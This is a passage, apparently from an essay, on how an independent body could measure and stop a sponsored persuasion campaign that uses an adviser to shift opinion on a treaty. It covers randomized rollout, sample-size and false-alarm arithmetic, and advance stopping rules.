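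An independent body could measure the campaign's effect on opinion by offering the adviser to randomly chosen areas first and comparing them with the rest, both immediately and months later. It should also test whether supporters can state the best objection to the treaty, since a campaign might raise support while making people worse at judging the treaty. Small effects would be easy to miss, because detecting a shift of one percentage point in a close vote would take about 39,000 people in each group, and more if neighbours in different areas talked to each other. Even a perfect measurement of how beliefs changed would not show whether the new ones were more accurate.

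Finally, the sponsor should commit in advance to stopping if, for example, the adviser's error rate passes a limit or independent experts sharply lower their estimate of the danger. Medical trials often have a monitoring board that can recommend stopping them early, and a campaign could give such a board the power to stop it. Frequent checks can cause false alarms. If each monthly check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping a sound campaign, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year is about 46%. A looser limit would reduce false alarms but let more bad campaigns continue.

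A campaign is more likely to continue for too long when the danger remains a forecast for decades, because clear evidence against it may never arrive. The campaign should therefore also stop if a set period passes without new evidence supporting the sponsor's original estimate.
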